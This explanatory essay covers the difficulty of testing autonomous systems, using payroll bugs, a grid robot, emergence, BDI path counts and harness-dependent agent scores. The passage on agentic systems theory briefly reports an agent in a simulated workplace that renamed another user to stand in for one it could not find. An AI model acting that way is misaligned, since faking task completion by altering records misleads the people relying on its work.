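# Why autonomous systems are hard to test and debug, and how far people can understand machine behaviour

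## What do testing and debugging take for granted?

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and checking whether it does what it should. Debugging means finding out why a program went wrong and fixing it. Engineers developed both practices largely on programs that take in data, compute something and return an answer. An autonomous system, by contrast, is a machine or program that senses its surroundings and chooses its own actions over time without step-by-step human control. Examples include self-driving cars, warehouse robots, and AI agents that read email, browse the web and write code for people.

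Autonomous systems such as self-driving cars are hard to test because their behaviour depends on the traffic around them, and nobody can list every traffic situation in advance. They are also hard to understand. When a car brakes for no visible reason, its engineers often cannot find the explanation by reading its program, so they have to guess, as anyone else would, what the car "thought" was there. The source of these problems is easier to see if we start with a program that has few of them.

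### A payroll program and its tests

A hospital's payroll program reads when each employee clocked in and out, multiplies the hours by a rate, and prints the pay. A tester checks it by writing a test case, which is an input and its expected output. A nurse on $20 an hour who works from 22:00 on Tuesday to 06:00 on Wednesday has worked eight hours, so the expected output is $160. The IEEE Computer Society's *SWEBOK Guide V4.0*, a handbook of accepted knowledge in software engineering, lists further items for a full test case, such as timing conditions and the procedure to follow, because the same input can produce different behaviour when the program's internal state or its surroundings differ.

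Testers need some way to decide whether $160 is right, which they call a test oracle. It may be a person with a calculator, the written pay agreement, or an older program that the accountants already trust. The *SWEBOK Guide* also allows for oracles that cannot decide, in which case the tester records the result as inconclusive.

Nobody can try every input. Within one week, a single shift can start and end at about 50.8 million different pairs of minutes, and adding a second shift or a tax code would increase the number of combinations further. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Software and systems engineering* (2022), the international standard on the general concepts of software testing, therefore presents testing as sampling. The seven principles in ISTQB's *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024), the course outline for an entry-level testing certificate, include that exhaustive testing is impossible and that tests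 can show the presence of defects but cannot prove their absence.

Testers can only try a sample of a program's possible runs, so they want to measure how thorough that sample was. The usual measure is coverage, the share of a program's statements, branches (the possible outcomes of each decision in the code) or paths (complete routes through the code) that a set of tests runs. Tools measure coverage by inserting small probes into the program and counting the ones that the tests trigger.

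Now suppose the programmer calculated the length of a shift by subtracting the clock time at the start from the clock time at the end. This gives the right answer on all but two nights of the year. On the Saturday night in autumn when the clocks go back, a shift from 22:00 to 06:00 lasts nine hours, but the program pays for eight. In spring, when they go forward, it pays for an hour that nobody worked. The subtraction is a fault, which means a defect in the system, and the wrong payslip is a failure, which means behaviour that departs from what the hospital required. According to ISTQB, human mistakes lead to faults, and some faults cause a failure whenever the faulty code runs, others only in particular circumstances, and some never.

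Coverage gives no warning here. One ordinary Tuesday shift is enough to exercise the faulty line, and the tool will report it as covered.

### How the fault gets found

ISTQB divides debugging into reproducing the failure, diagnosing it and fixing the defect, followed by further tests. In practice, diagnosis means narrowing down the conditions under which the failure occurs and then finding the fault.

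The nurse complains that her October pay is $20 short. A developer enters her clock times into a test copy of the program and gets $160 again instead of $180, so the failure is reproducible. The developer then changes one thing at a time. The program gives the right result for the same shift a week earlier and for a day shift on the Sunday, but it also makes a colleague's shift across the same night an hour short. These results narrow the problem to shifts that span the clock change. Only one part of the program deals with the length of shifts, and the developer reads it and finds the faulty subtraction. The developer repairs it by converting both times to universal time, which has no summer time, before subtracting.

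After the repair, the developer runs the nurse's shift again and gets $180. ISTQB calls this confirmation testing. The developer then reruns the older test cases, all of which passed before, to check whether the repair has broken anything else. This is regression testing, and it matters because repairs often introduce new faults.

### Four assumptions

Nothing in this story is remarkable, which makes it easy to miss how much had to be true for it to work.

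1. People can state the right output. Pay is hours times rate, and anyone with the pay agreement can check the sum.
2. The tests represent real use. The hospital knows its shift patterns and could write down how often each kind occurs. Engineers call such a list an operational profile, and a sample that follows it tells the hospital something about next month's payslips.
3. Engineers can repeat a run. The same clock times give the same $160 on the developer's machine as they did in the payroll office.
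4. A failure leads back to a faulty part. There was one bad line, and changing it cured the problem.

The textbooks do not list these assumptions, but the first two are implicit in the *SWEBOK Guide*'s definition of testing, which refers to "expected" behaviours and to test cases "suitably selected" from a usually infinite domain. ISTQB's account of debugging relies on the other two. If the developer cannot reproduce a failure, a clean run after the repair is little evidence that the repair worked, because the failure might not have recurred even without the repair.

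Large conventional systems have strained all four assumptions for decades. Suppose two payroll clerks open the same employee's record and save different changes at almost the same time. Which change survives depends on timing that neither clerk can see, so a developer who repeats their keystrokes may get the other result. Nondeterminism is different behaviour on repeated runs that appear to start from the same conditions. It comes with any concurrent program, meaning one that does several things at once. Distributed applications, which run across many connected computers, add a mix of operating systems, browsers and hardware that no test laboratory fully matches. The *SWEBOK Guide* reports that methods which work up through a hierarchy of components are difficult to use on such applications.

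Tracing a failure to its cause is also less straightforward than the payroll story suggests. According to the *SWEBOK Guide*, no theoretical criterion settles, in general, which fault caused an observed failure. In the case of the nurse's payslip, the developer changed the subtraction, but the hospital could instead have bought time clocks that record universal time, and the old subtraction would then have been correct. Whether the fault was in the program or in the time clock depends partly on which one somebody decides to change. Stating the right output can be difficult too, because, as ISTQB warns, a system can meet every written requirement and still fail to give its users what they need.

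So a payroll program and an autonomous system differ in degree. Conventional testing relies on regularity and control. Employees with 41 and 42 hours go through the same formula, so one test can stand in for many cases, and a determined developer can freeze the database and replay the two clerks' saves in either order. Testers can rely less on both regularity and control as a program makes more of its own decisions in surroundings that its makers do not control.

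IDA, a research institute that works on US defence questions, attributes the problem to the systems' decision processes. An autonomous system interprets sensor data, models its environment, considers its goals, picks a course of action and observes what happened, and it may keep changing its own logic after it enters service. IDA concludes that normal testing cannot cover every decision context the system could face. The same is true of payroll software, because normal testing cannot cover every payslip. IDA's stronger argument is that commanders and operators need the system to perform dependably in situations that may differ significantly from anything in the tests, which a payroll office seldom needs.

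### What counts as autonomous

Published definitions of autonomous systems share a main idea but differ in detail. Pattie Maes (1995) described autonomous agents as computational systems that sense and act in a complex, dynamic environment, and by doing so achieve the goals they were designed for. *Is It an Agent, or Just a Program?* (Franklin and Graesser, 1997) defines an autonomous agent as a system that is part of its environment and acts on it over time in pursuit of its own agenda, in a way that affects what it will sense later. Under this definition, the paper accepts a thermostat as an agent at the very bottom of the scale. *Concepts in Testing of Autonomous Systems* (Song, Engström and Runeson, 2021) draws on both research papers and practitioners to define an autonomous system as one that can perform certain tasks in an unstructured environment without human supervision.

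Franklin and Graesser's last clause is the most useful one for a tester. A car that brakes changes what the driver behind it does, and the car must then respond to that. Its later inputs therefore depend partly on its earlier outputs, whereas a payroll run does not alter the hours people worked. A tester cannot write down all the inputs to a system like the car beforehand, because some of them do not exist until the system acts.

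Some of the people Song and colleagues interviewed said a system must learn to go beyond its explicit programming to count as autonomous, while others included rule-based systems that handle their tasks unaided. The researchers treat autonomy as a matter of level, like the car industry's six-level scale for automated driving, and count both kinds. They also count systems with no body, such as software that manages investments. Including rule-based systems seems right for testing purposes, since even a system with fixed rules is hard to test in a busy street.

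By this definition, a warehouse robot, a self-driving car and a language-model agent are all autonomous systems. The agent is the least familiar of the three. It consists of a language model, which is a program trained on a large amount of text to produce text, and a harness, which is the surrounding software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions during a task. The model receives files, web pages and error messages from the harness, and acts by issuing commands that the harness carries out. As with the car, its actions affect what it receives next. If it deletes a file, for example, the next directory listing will be different.

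### The difficulties that researchers and engineers named

Song and colleagues studied what makes these systems hard to test in practice. They reviewed 45 papers, held an online focus group in April 2020 with eight people from a network of testers in southern Sweden, and then interviewed five practitioners in the automotive, mobility and manufacturing industries. They coded the material from each source separately by theme, then merged the results into four classes of difficulty.

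The first is the unpredictable environment. A satellite has to cope for years with whatever conditions it meets, and nobody can realistically step in after launch. A system that learns in service may also respond differently to an input it has already handled. The environment therefore weakens the assumptions that tests are representative and that runs are repeatable.

Both the system and the scenarios it faces are complex. Checking the code of a component that has learned from data is not enough, because the data have also shaped its behaviour. The study describes unit tests (tests of single pieces), component tests and code review as inadequate for such systems. A decision may pass through hundreds of layers of a neural network and involve millions of parameters, so there is no obvious equivalent of the bad line in the payroll program. Engineers also struggle to record and replicate failures,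 especially crashes and near-crashes, and to identify which objects in a scenario caused the result.

One of the study's examples is a man who pulled 99 mobile phones in a cart and caused Google Maps to show a traffic jam. Song and colleagues rightly treat this as an attack. It is also hard to identify a faulty part, because the phones really were there and moving slowly.

The third class is access to data. Testers need large amounts of realistic data, which somebody has to collect, label and check. Without it, a team cannot tell whether its tests resemble real use. One interviewee described a struggle between organisations over who owned the data.

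The last class is a lack of standards. The study lists several unsettled questions, including how to specify requirements, which oracle should decide whether a test passes, and how to run a regression test when the system changes during testing. These are gaps in the first assumption. If nobody has agreed what the car should do when a cyclist wobbles, the tester has nothing to compare the car's behaviour with.

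The study's evidence is limited. The focus group was a convenience sample that included several academics, and only five people were interviewed. The classification records what knowledgeable people worried about, not how often each difficulty causes a bad system to pass its tests. The study also predates the spread of language-model agents, and its class of missing standards has probably aged the most. Still, the literature and the practitioners largely agreed. One notable finding was that conventional testing still took up most of the effort and resources, even though the researchers judged it inadequate for systems of this kind.

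### When the program text does not explain the behaviour

The payroll developer found the answer by reading a line of code. When a robot vacuum cleaner will not cross a black rug, its code may contain no mistake. Its sensors shine infrared light at the floor and register a weak reflection as the edge of a staircase. Black wool reflects very little of this light, so the robot stops at the rug. This is a small case of emergent behaviour, a pattern that arises from the interaction of parts, or of a system and its environment, and is not stated in any of them.

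The owner, who has never seen the code, will probably say that the robot thinks the rug is a hole. The owner is using theory of mind, the ability to explain and predict others' behaviour by attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to them. People use it on one another all day, mostly without noticing.

An engineer who knows about the infrared sensors has a mental model, which is a person's working idea of how a particular system operates and what it will do. It may be rough or partly wrong and still be good enough to act on.

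People use both kinds of explanation because they need predictions, and the program text does not supply them in a usable form. The short explanation "It thinks the rug is a hole" correctly predicts that the robot will probably refuse other black rugs too. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting things the intentional stance. With a mental model, the engineer can also suggest a repair, such as a brighter light, and predict that a glossy black tile might cause no trouble. But an owner who uses the same ability on the same evidence may decide that the robot dislikes the dining room, and will then keep expecting trouble there after the rug has gone.

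## Why is the behaviour not written in the program?

The vacuum cleaner that stops at a black rug runs a long program, so its owner could reasonably suspect that some line in it explains why it stops. No one could suspect this of a much simpler robot, because its whole program fits in one sentence.

### A robot with one rule

The robot works in a room of 5 by 5 cells. At each step, it moves forward if the cell ahead is free and otherwise turns right on the spot. It starts in the top-left corner, facing east. A charger in the bottom-left corner tops up the battery whenever the robot rolls over it.

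In the empty room, the robot follows the top wall to the corner, turns right, goes down the right-hand wall and continues around the edge back to where it started. A lap takes 16 moves and four turns and passes through 16 cells, including the charger.

Now somebody leaves a box in the third cell down the right-hand wall. The robot's first six steps are the same as before. At the seventh it faces the box, so it turns right and crosses the room along the second row. At the left-hand wall it turns right again, moves up into its starting corner and turns to face east. It then repeats this loop of 10 cells until its battery is flat, without ever reaching the charger.

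```
Empty room      With a box

S o o o o       S o o o o
o . . . o       o o o o o
o . . . o       . . . . B
o . . . o       . . . . .
C o o o o       C . . . .
```

In these plans, S is the start, C the charger and B the box, and the letter o marks the other cells on the robot's route.

A developer who looked for a faulty line, as they would with a payroll bug, would find none. The rule has two branches, and both run in both rooms, so a coverage tool would report 100% for each. Changing "right" to "left" fixes the problem in this room, because the robot ends up circling the bottom two rows and passing over the charger. But if the box is halfway down the left-hand wall, a left-turning robot never reaches the charger, while a right-turning robot still does.

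### Two equations and one path

Mathematicians would describe the robot and its room as two coupled dynamical systems. A dynamical system is a set of possible states with a rule that leads from each state to the next. Two such systems are coupled when the next state of each depends on the other. Beer (1995), in *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on Agent-Environment Interaction*, proposed this as a general framework for autonomous agents, in which agent and environment together produce the agent's behaviour. He used it to build a walking controller for a legged agent and then to analyse how the agent walked.

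Beer worked in continuous time. *G-systems and 4E Cognitive Science* (2025) gives a version in discrete steps, which suits the grid robot better:

x′ = f(x, π(i))

i′ = φ(i, h(x′))

Here x is the external state, i is the agent's internal state, and a prime marks the value at the next step. The policy π maps the internal state to an action. The function f gives the external state that results from the action, h turns that new state into a sensor reading, and φ updates the internal state from that reading.

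The grid robot's internal state has two values, "free" and "blocked", depending on the latest reading of its front sensor. Its policy is to move when the state is "free" and turn right when it is "blocked", and φ replaces the old reading with the new one. Everything else belongs to x, including the walls, the box, and the robot's position and heading. The robot has no map and no record of where it has been, and nothing in it refers to a charger.

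We can work out the robot's path only by alternating between the two equations, because each action depends on the current reading and leads to the next one. With the robot's equation alone, we can work out its response to any sequence of readings, but we do not know which readings it will get. The room's equation tells us where each action would lead from each cell, but not which action the robot will take.

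The outcome also depends on the combined initial state of agent and environment, as Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) stress in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. If we start the robot in the middle of the room with the box, facing east, it rolls over the charger once and then joins the loop in the top two rows. All 96 combinations of starting cell and heading in that room eventually lead to the same loop.

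Virgo and colleagues use this kind of analysis to define when an agent does its job. An observer first chooses a "good set" of acceptable states. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a non-empty group of states that the combined system never leaves once it enters. Suppose the owner accepts any state from which the robot will reach the charger within 20 steps. In the empty room, the 20 states that make up a lap form such a group. In the room with the box, no such group exists because every path ends in the top loop. The owner therefore can't determine whether the robot is a good regulator by inspecting the robot alone, because the answer also depends on the room.

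Coupling can even produce behaviour that the controller could not produce in isolation. Take a controller with a single continuous variable and no inputs. Its value can rise, fall or settle, but it cannot cycle, because to return to an earlier value it would have to move back through values at which its own equation moves it forward. *The Dynamically Extended Mind* (2013) describes a small simulation in which such one-variable controllers interact through their bodies and surroundings, and the paper reports activity that includes chaos, which an isolated system can only show with at least three variables. It does not expect every coupled pair to do this. (Mathematicians, confusingly, call the isolated system "autonomous" and the coupled one "non-autonomous", so an autonomous robot is a non-autonomous system in their sense.)

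Nobody can write down f for a real street. Harel, Marron and Sifakis (*Autonomics*, 2019) point out that new objects and events keep appearing in the environment, and that the number of possible combinations grows exponentially. Their example is a valet-parking robot, whose customers might ask whether it would notice a pet asleep under a car. They also argue that many of these difficulties would remain even if engineers solved every open problem in machine learning or went back to conventional programming. The grid robot supports this argument on a small scale, since it learns nothing and still ends up in a loop that its programmer never wrote.

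### Simon's ant and Braitenberg's vehicles

The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon makes a similar point in *The Psychology of Thinking*, where he describes an ant walking home across a beach, climbing slopes at an angle and going around pebbles. The route looks complicated when drawn on paper. Simon attributes most of the complication to the beach, and suggests that a machine of the ant's size with a few simple rules for slopes and obstacles might take much the same route. He adds that the ant deals with each obstacle only when it gets there, so it is easy to lure into long detours. The grid robot's loop is an endless detour of this kind.

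Simon presents this as an empirical hypothesis. We could test it by crediting the ant with a few simple properties and checking whether they account for its behaviour on this beach and on similar ones. The hypothesis does not cover the ant's cells, which are complex by any standard. Nor does it mean that the environment alone explains behaviour, since left-turning and right-turning robots take different routes through the same room. But Simon's argument does show that we cannot infer that a traveller is complicated just because its path is.

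In his book *Vehicles*, the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg describes thought experiments about simple machines. One machine has two light sensors at the front and a motor for each of its two wheels. If each sensor drives the motor on its own side, a lamp on the left makes the left wheel turn faster, and the vehicle veers right, away from the lamp. If the wires cross, the vehicle turns towards the lamp and speeds up as it gets closer. Anyone who saw the two vehicles without knowing about the wires might call the first timid and the second aggressive.

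Braitenberg drew a lesson from this that he called the law of "uphill analysis and downhill synthesis". Cosma Shalizi explains in a review of the book that designing a mechanism that does something is easier than working out how an existing one does it. One reason is that many mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Someone who has only watched the grid robot in the empty room cannot tell its rule from "follow the wall on your left" or "repeat this stored list of moves", because all three produce the same lap. With the box in place, the wall-follower goes around it and reaches the charger, the robot with the stored list pushes against the box, and the original robot turns away into its loop.

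Having the program does not remove the difficulty, as Beer showed in a later study, *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (2003). His simulated agent slides left and right to catch falling circles and avoid falling diamonds. Seven distance sensors feed a network of 14 artificial neurons, which drives two motors. An evolutionary algorithm, rather than Beer, set the strengths of the connections. It varied them over 80 generations and favoured agents that ended up close to circles and far from diamonds. The best agent scored an average of 99.83% on the 24 trials used during evolution.

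Beer knew every equation and every number in this agent, but still had to experiment to find out how it told the shapes apart. It first moves underneath the object, then scans back and forth across it. For a circle, the sweeps become smaller until the agent is centred, while for a diamond it makes one large movement away. No neuron contains this strategy, because the scanning changes what the sensors receive and those readings drive the scanning. The agent's mean score over 10,000 random starting positions was 97.08%. It did worse with circles that started in certain gaps between the 24 positions, and it always catches a diamond that starts exactly above it, because nothing in the body, network or scene favours left over right.

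### The layers beneath the program

A program depends on the machine it runs on as well as on surroundings like the room, the beach or the falling objects in the earlier examples. Harel and colleagues call the machine the internal environment, and include in it the processor, the batteries and the operating system.

*The epistemic opacity of autonomous systems and the ethical consequences* (Héder, 2020) explains how even processes inside the machine can produce behaviour its designer did not foresee. An autonomous car consists of layers, from the vehicle itself through the computer hardware and operating system to the driving software. Each lower layer sets limits on the one above it but leaves open what happens within those limits. Following the philosopher Michael Polanyi, Héder calls this dual control, and concludes that describing either layer alone is not enough to predict how the two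 will interact.

Héder's simplest example is a real system that plays noughts and crosses with DNA molecules. Given the right input molecules, it always responds with a good move, but the game's algorithm cannot check whether the chemistry is still working. Héder then imagines the same system on board a self-driving vehicle, where the algorithm steers its own hardware into acidic surroundings and the hardware fails. The grid robot does something similar when its rule drains the battery that the rule needs. A proof that an algorithm behaves correctly therefore holds only while the layers below it keep working, and the algorithm's own actions can stop them from working.

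In a thought experiment, Héder describes two self-driving cars that are identical except that one is bright yellow and the other pale grey. The grey car has more accidents with pedestrians because they do not see it as easily. Both cars run the same software, and no drawing or source file treats colour as relevant to driving. The example shows how part of a system's behaviour can depend on what other people perceive. Héder notes that every design leaves many details like colour unspecified.

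In Héder's last example, a processor slows down when it gets too hot, so it may complete fewer calculations on a hot day. Engineers can guarantee a minimum number, which ensures that the car gets an answer in time. When the processor is cooler, the software can use the spare capacity to classify an object more accurately or locate the car more precisely. The car may therefore recognise a cyclist on one occasion and do worse on another, with the same program and the same scene. The designers could prevent this by always holding the software to the minimum, but Héder thinks that would make no sense because it would lose useful accuracy. He may be right, but then the designers are choosing to accept some of the unpredictability.

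Héder overstates his case when he says there is no way to foresee these variations. Engineers can test a processor at several temperatures, and an insurer could compare accident rates by paint colour after a few years. His argument is stronger for factors that nobody has thought of. A team that has never considered paint will not test its effect, and the first evidence may come from accidents.

### One model, two scores

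In a language-model agent, the harness stands between the model and the rest of the world, and it can matter as much as the box did for the robot. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, shows how much. It reports how Astra performed on small turn-based games that come without instructions. Players have to find out the rules and the goal by acting, and people can solve all of the games.

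ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, ran Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for models from every company and carries forward only the notes the model keeps. The Provider Adapter uses features OpenAI designed for its own model. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning state between requests and condenses long conversations so that earlier work remains usable. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

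| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's best scores, published on the same day, were 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with the other. The model was the same, and the games have fixed, deterministic mechanics. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none" than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

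In terms of the two equations, the harnesses differ in φ, the function that determines what the agent carries over from one step to the next. Because they differ in two ways, we cannot tell from these scores whether the preserved reasoning or the condensed conversation made more of the difference. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under equal conditions and the Provider Adapter to see what a model can do with its maker's own tools, so neither score is the true one. Comparisons can mislead when people leave out the name of the harness. According to TNW, a widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score came from the Standard harness. TNW admits that it also published Astra's figure in this way.

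Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) had warned in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* that researchers who study models in isolation will underestimate the abilities and risks of agents built from them. They expect that interacting with tools, people and other agents will give an agent some abilities that its model lacks. Their position paper relies mostly on existing literature, and the Astra scores are better evidence for the part about tools and memory. They also mention an agent in a simulated workplace that could not find a particular user, so it gave another user that name. It could do this only because the simulation let it rename people.

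### Does "emergent" only name our ignorance?

The loop in the top two rows fits the usual definition of emergent behaviour, since neither the rule nor the room contains it. John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, comes close to saying that "emergent" just means the programmer failed to foresee it. In *On Emergent Misbehavior*, he contrasts emergent properties with resultant ones, which follow straightforwardly from the parts. His example is the traffic jam, which looks emergent if our model describes only how individual cars drive. We can explain the jam once we add the rule that faster cars in heavy traffic cannot overtake and have to brake. In his view, properties are emergent until somebody learns to explain them, and then they become resultant.

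He is right about the grid robot, at least. Apart from the start and the charger, there are 23 cells where the box could stand. Tracing the robot's path for each shows that nine positions in the middle of the room make no difference. Seven along the top and left-hand walls shorten the lap but leave the charger on it. The remaining seven, down the right-hand wall below the corner and along the bottom, stop the robot from reaching the charger. Few people would guess this pattern from the rule, but anyone who has seen it can predict the outcome for the next box without tracing the path, so the loop has become resultant.

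In 1997 the philosopher Mark Bedau gave a stricter definition of emergence, which does not depend on surprise. A large-scale state of a system is weakly emergent if we can derive it from the rules for the system's small parts and its external conditions, "but only by simulation" (quoted in Baker's *Emergence and Simulation*). "Weak" here means that nothing mysterious is involved, since every step follows from the one before, but we can't find the result without working through the steps. The grid robot's loop is not weakly emergent, because we have just found a way to predict it without simulating every step.

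Bedau's own examples mostly come from the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway. It runs on an endless grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a living cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. These rules are simple, but mathematicians have proved that no general method can decide, for every starting pattern, whether it will eventually die out. Someone who knows the rules and the pattern completely may still have to run the game to find out what happens. Even if this counts as ignorance, a better theory won't remove it. Rushby accepts part of this, since he says that some complex systems have no accurate description simpler than the system itself.

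A meaningless jumble of cells may also be impossible to predict without running the game, but few people would call it emergent. In *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, Berenstain therefore adds a second condition beyond the need for a simulation: the large-scale states must be compressible, which means that a description shorter than a full list captures them. "It circles the top two rows for ever" is such a description. Berenstain argues that this condition makes weak emergence a fact about the world, rather than just a gap in our knowledge, as critics had seen it.

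A tester does not need to settle that dispute. Calling the loop "emergent" does not explain it, and the sceptic is right to distrust the word when it replaces an explanation. But the external conditions in Bedau's definition matter for testing, because even a simulation has to include a room. A programmer who understands the grid robot's rule perfectly still cannot say whether it will reach the charger without knowing where the box is, and studying the program for longer will not supply that information.

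Rushby identifies two ways a system can fail even after engineers have verified all its components and the requirements they wrote for the whole. They may have left out a requirement. Nobody required the grid robot to return to its charger, and a self-driving car's brake can be specified without mentioning collisions, although the car has to avoid them. They may also have missed an interaction. Two components can work correctly together until a third fails and disturbs them both. Rushby says this is why the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies only complete aircraft and engines. The grid robot's programmer could check all 23 positions of one box in an afternoon, but a room with several pieces of furniture, and people who move them, has far more arrangements than anyone could try.

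## How many tests would be enough?

The grid robot can be tested exhaustively in small rooms where nothing moves, because a computer can try far more arrangements of furniture than the programmer could by hand. If each of the 24 cells other than the robot's starting cell, including the one with the charger, may or may not hold a box, there are 2^24, or 16,777,216, possible rooms. The robot has at most 100 combinations of cell and heading, so it must start to repeat itself within 100 steps, and a laptop can simulate every room in a few minutes.

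Testing every case soon becomes impossible. A room of 10 by 10 cells has about 6 × 10^29 arrangements of boxes, and a computer checking a billion every second would take about 20 trillion years to get through them. Adding a moving person also multiplies the cases, even in the small room. If the person can stay put or move to one of the four neighbouring cells at each step, there are up to 5^20 possible routes over 20 steps, about 95 trillion, for each arrangement of the boxes.

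Many of these rooms do not need a separate test. Nothing in the nine middle cells affects the robot's lap of the empty room, so one run covers 2^9, or 512, rooms. The run with a box in the third cell down the right-hand wall covers 16,384, because the robot never senses the other 14 cells in the bottom three rows. The payroll tester grouped cases in the same way, and used one test for employees with 41 and 42 hours. But we can group the rooms only because we know the rule and what the sensor detects. Engineers working on a neural network that steers a car from camera images have no comparable way of knowing which street scenes the network will treat alike.

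### Counting an agent's paths

A tester can count the courses of action open to a program instead of counting situations. Winikoff and Cranefield did this in *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems* (2014) for belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, a common design in which the programmer writes several plans for each goal. In one of their examples, an agent has to get home and can take the train, cycle or catch the bus. Each plan lists the conditions under which it applies, such as dry weather for cycling, and its steps can set further goals with their own plans.

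Suppose every goal has j plans, every plan above the bottom layer has k subgoals, and there are d layers of goals. If no step ever goes wrong, the number of ways to achieve the top goal is

n(0) = 1

n(d) = j × n(d−1)^k

The agent needs only one of the j plans, so we add up the number of paths through each plan, but it has to achieve all k subgoals of that plan, so we multiply the number of paths through each subgoal. With j = k = 3, one layer gives 3 paths, two layers give 3 × 3^3 = 81, and three layers give 3 × 81^3 = 3^13 = 1,594,323. The three-layer agent is a fairly small program, with 91 goals, 273 plans and 363 actions. A single successful run uses 25 of those actions.

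Steps do go wrong, of course. If any action can fail and the agent then gives up, there are another 6,337,425 paths on which it does not achieve its goal. (A failed plan is not necessarily a failure in the tester's sense, because an agent that gives up on a route when an accident has blocked the only bridge is behaving correctly.)

When a plan fails, most BDI agents try another. Suppose the three ways of getting home each consist of a single action. Without recovery, there are three successful paths. Recovery raises that to 15, made up of three where the first plan tried works, six where the second does and six where the third does. There are also six orders in which all three can fail. Every subgoal now has more possibilities, and the formula multiplies them at the next layer. Winikoff and Cranefield report the figures for three layers, and the first two rows of this table come from their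 formulas.

| Layers of goals | Successful, no recovery | Failed, no recovery | Successful, with recovery | Failed, with recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 15 | 6 |
| 2 | 81 | 237 | about 519 billion | about 778 billion |
| 3 | 1,594,323 | 6,337,425 | about 1.02 × 10^107 | about 2.56 × 10^107 |

Recovery makes it infeasible to test the agent path by path, but it also makes the agent much more dependable. If each action has an independent 5% chance of failing, the three-layer agent fails to achieve its goal 72% of the time without recovery and 0.81% of the time with it.

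The figure of 10^107 paths assumes a perfectly regular tree, which Winikoff and Cranefield themselves call "clearly unrealistic". Many of the paths also require an implausible number of actions to fail. In a smaller agent, with two plans per goal, two subgoals per plan and two layers, only 426 of the 2,946 paths contain two or fewer failed actions. Testers rarely try to cover every path even in ordinary software, since a single loop can make the number infinite. Winikoff and Cranefield defend the requirement for agents because an agent's history matters, and a plan that works as the agent's first move may not work after an abandoned plan has changed things. That is a good reason to test some histories, but it does not show that 10^107 of them differ in any way that matters, just as the 512 rooms did not need separate tests. However, counting paths can also understate the testing needed because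 it ignores the values of variables, so a program that only squares a number has one path but any number of inputs.

In *BDI Agent Testability Revisited*, Winikoff (2017) repeated the analysis with a much weaker standard that only requires the tests to take every branch of the program at least once. The three-layer agent then needs 6,391 tests, which is quite feasible. A conventional program of the same size needs at most 363, or 1,801 if one statement in a hundred handles exceptions, so the agent is still harder to test. Winikoff stresses that testers regard this standard as a minimum. The grid robot illustrates why, since it meets the standard in one lap of the empty room.

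### States that a tester cannot see

These counts require the program text. A tester who has only the finished machine can feed it inputs and watch the outputs, but this is hard when the machine retains information from earlier inputs.

The cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster called a machine "trivial" if it has no internal state and always gives the same output for the same input. If such a machine has four possible inputs, four tests show everything it can do. In a non-trivial machine, each input can also change an internal state, and the next output depends on that state. Pressing the same button twice can therefore produce different results even when the machine is working correctly.

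Riegler, in *The paradox of autonomy*, puts the number of possible boxes with four inputs, four internal states and four outputs at 2^32, or about 4 billion. That is too low. Each of the 16 combinations of input and state can lead to any of four outputs, so there are 4^16 = 2^32 possible output rules. The box also needs a rule for its next state, and there are another 2^32 of those, so the total is 2^64, or about 1.8 × 10^19. Some of these boxes behave identically, for instance when only the labels of their states differ. There are only 256 trivial machines with the same inputs and outputs.

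A tester who knows that the box has four states can still make progress. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Automata, experiments with*, a tester can always tell apart any two states of a machine with r distinct states using a sequence of r − 1 inputs, so three inputs are enough for this box. Most machines need far fewer inputs than the worst case. Suppose a machine with 65,536 states, two possible inputs and two possible outputs started in one of two known states. Finding out which one takes 65,535 inputs in the worst case, but eight are enough for almost all such machines.

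If the tester knows no upper limit on the number of states, however, no finite experiment can identify the machine, as the mathematician Edward Moore proved in 1956. Suppose the longest sequence a tester tries has 1,000 inputs, and the machine shows a green light throughout. A machine that counts its inputs and turns the light red at the 1,001st would have passed the same test. A test of 10,000 inputs would likewise miss a machine that turns the light red at the 10,001st. The Encyclopedia adds that a large share of machines with an unknown number of states can still be identified, so Moore's result rules out only a method that always works.

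Programmers build machines like the counting machine by accident. If a program counts milliseconds in a 32-bit variable, the variable runs out of numbers after 49.7 days, so a six-week test would not reveal the problem. An AI agent that keeps notes in files has a far larger internal state than this program, and that state changes with every task.

### Three divided by p

A tester who gives up on certainty can ask a more modest question: how often will the system fail in use? Suppose it fails in any one trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. The probability that n trials in a row go well is (1 − p)^n. We want n to be so large that this would happen only 5% of the time:

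(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The last step works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. So about 3,000 trials without a failure support the claim, with 95% confidence, that the system fails less than once in 1,000 trials. The 95% means that if the true failure rate were one in 1,000 or worse, a tester would see no failures in that many trials at most one time in 20.

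This formula does not include the size of the system. The same number of trials is enough whether the agent has 81 paths or 10^107, provided the tester draws the trials from the same distribution as real use. This is the best answer to the concern about the huge numbers above, and it is also why an opinion poll does not need to be larger in a larger country. But rare failures need a great many trials.

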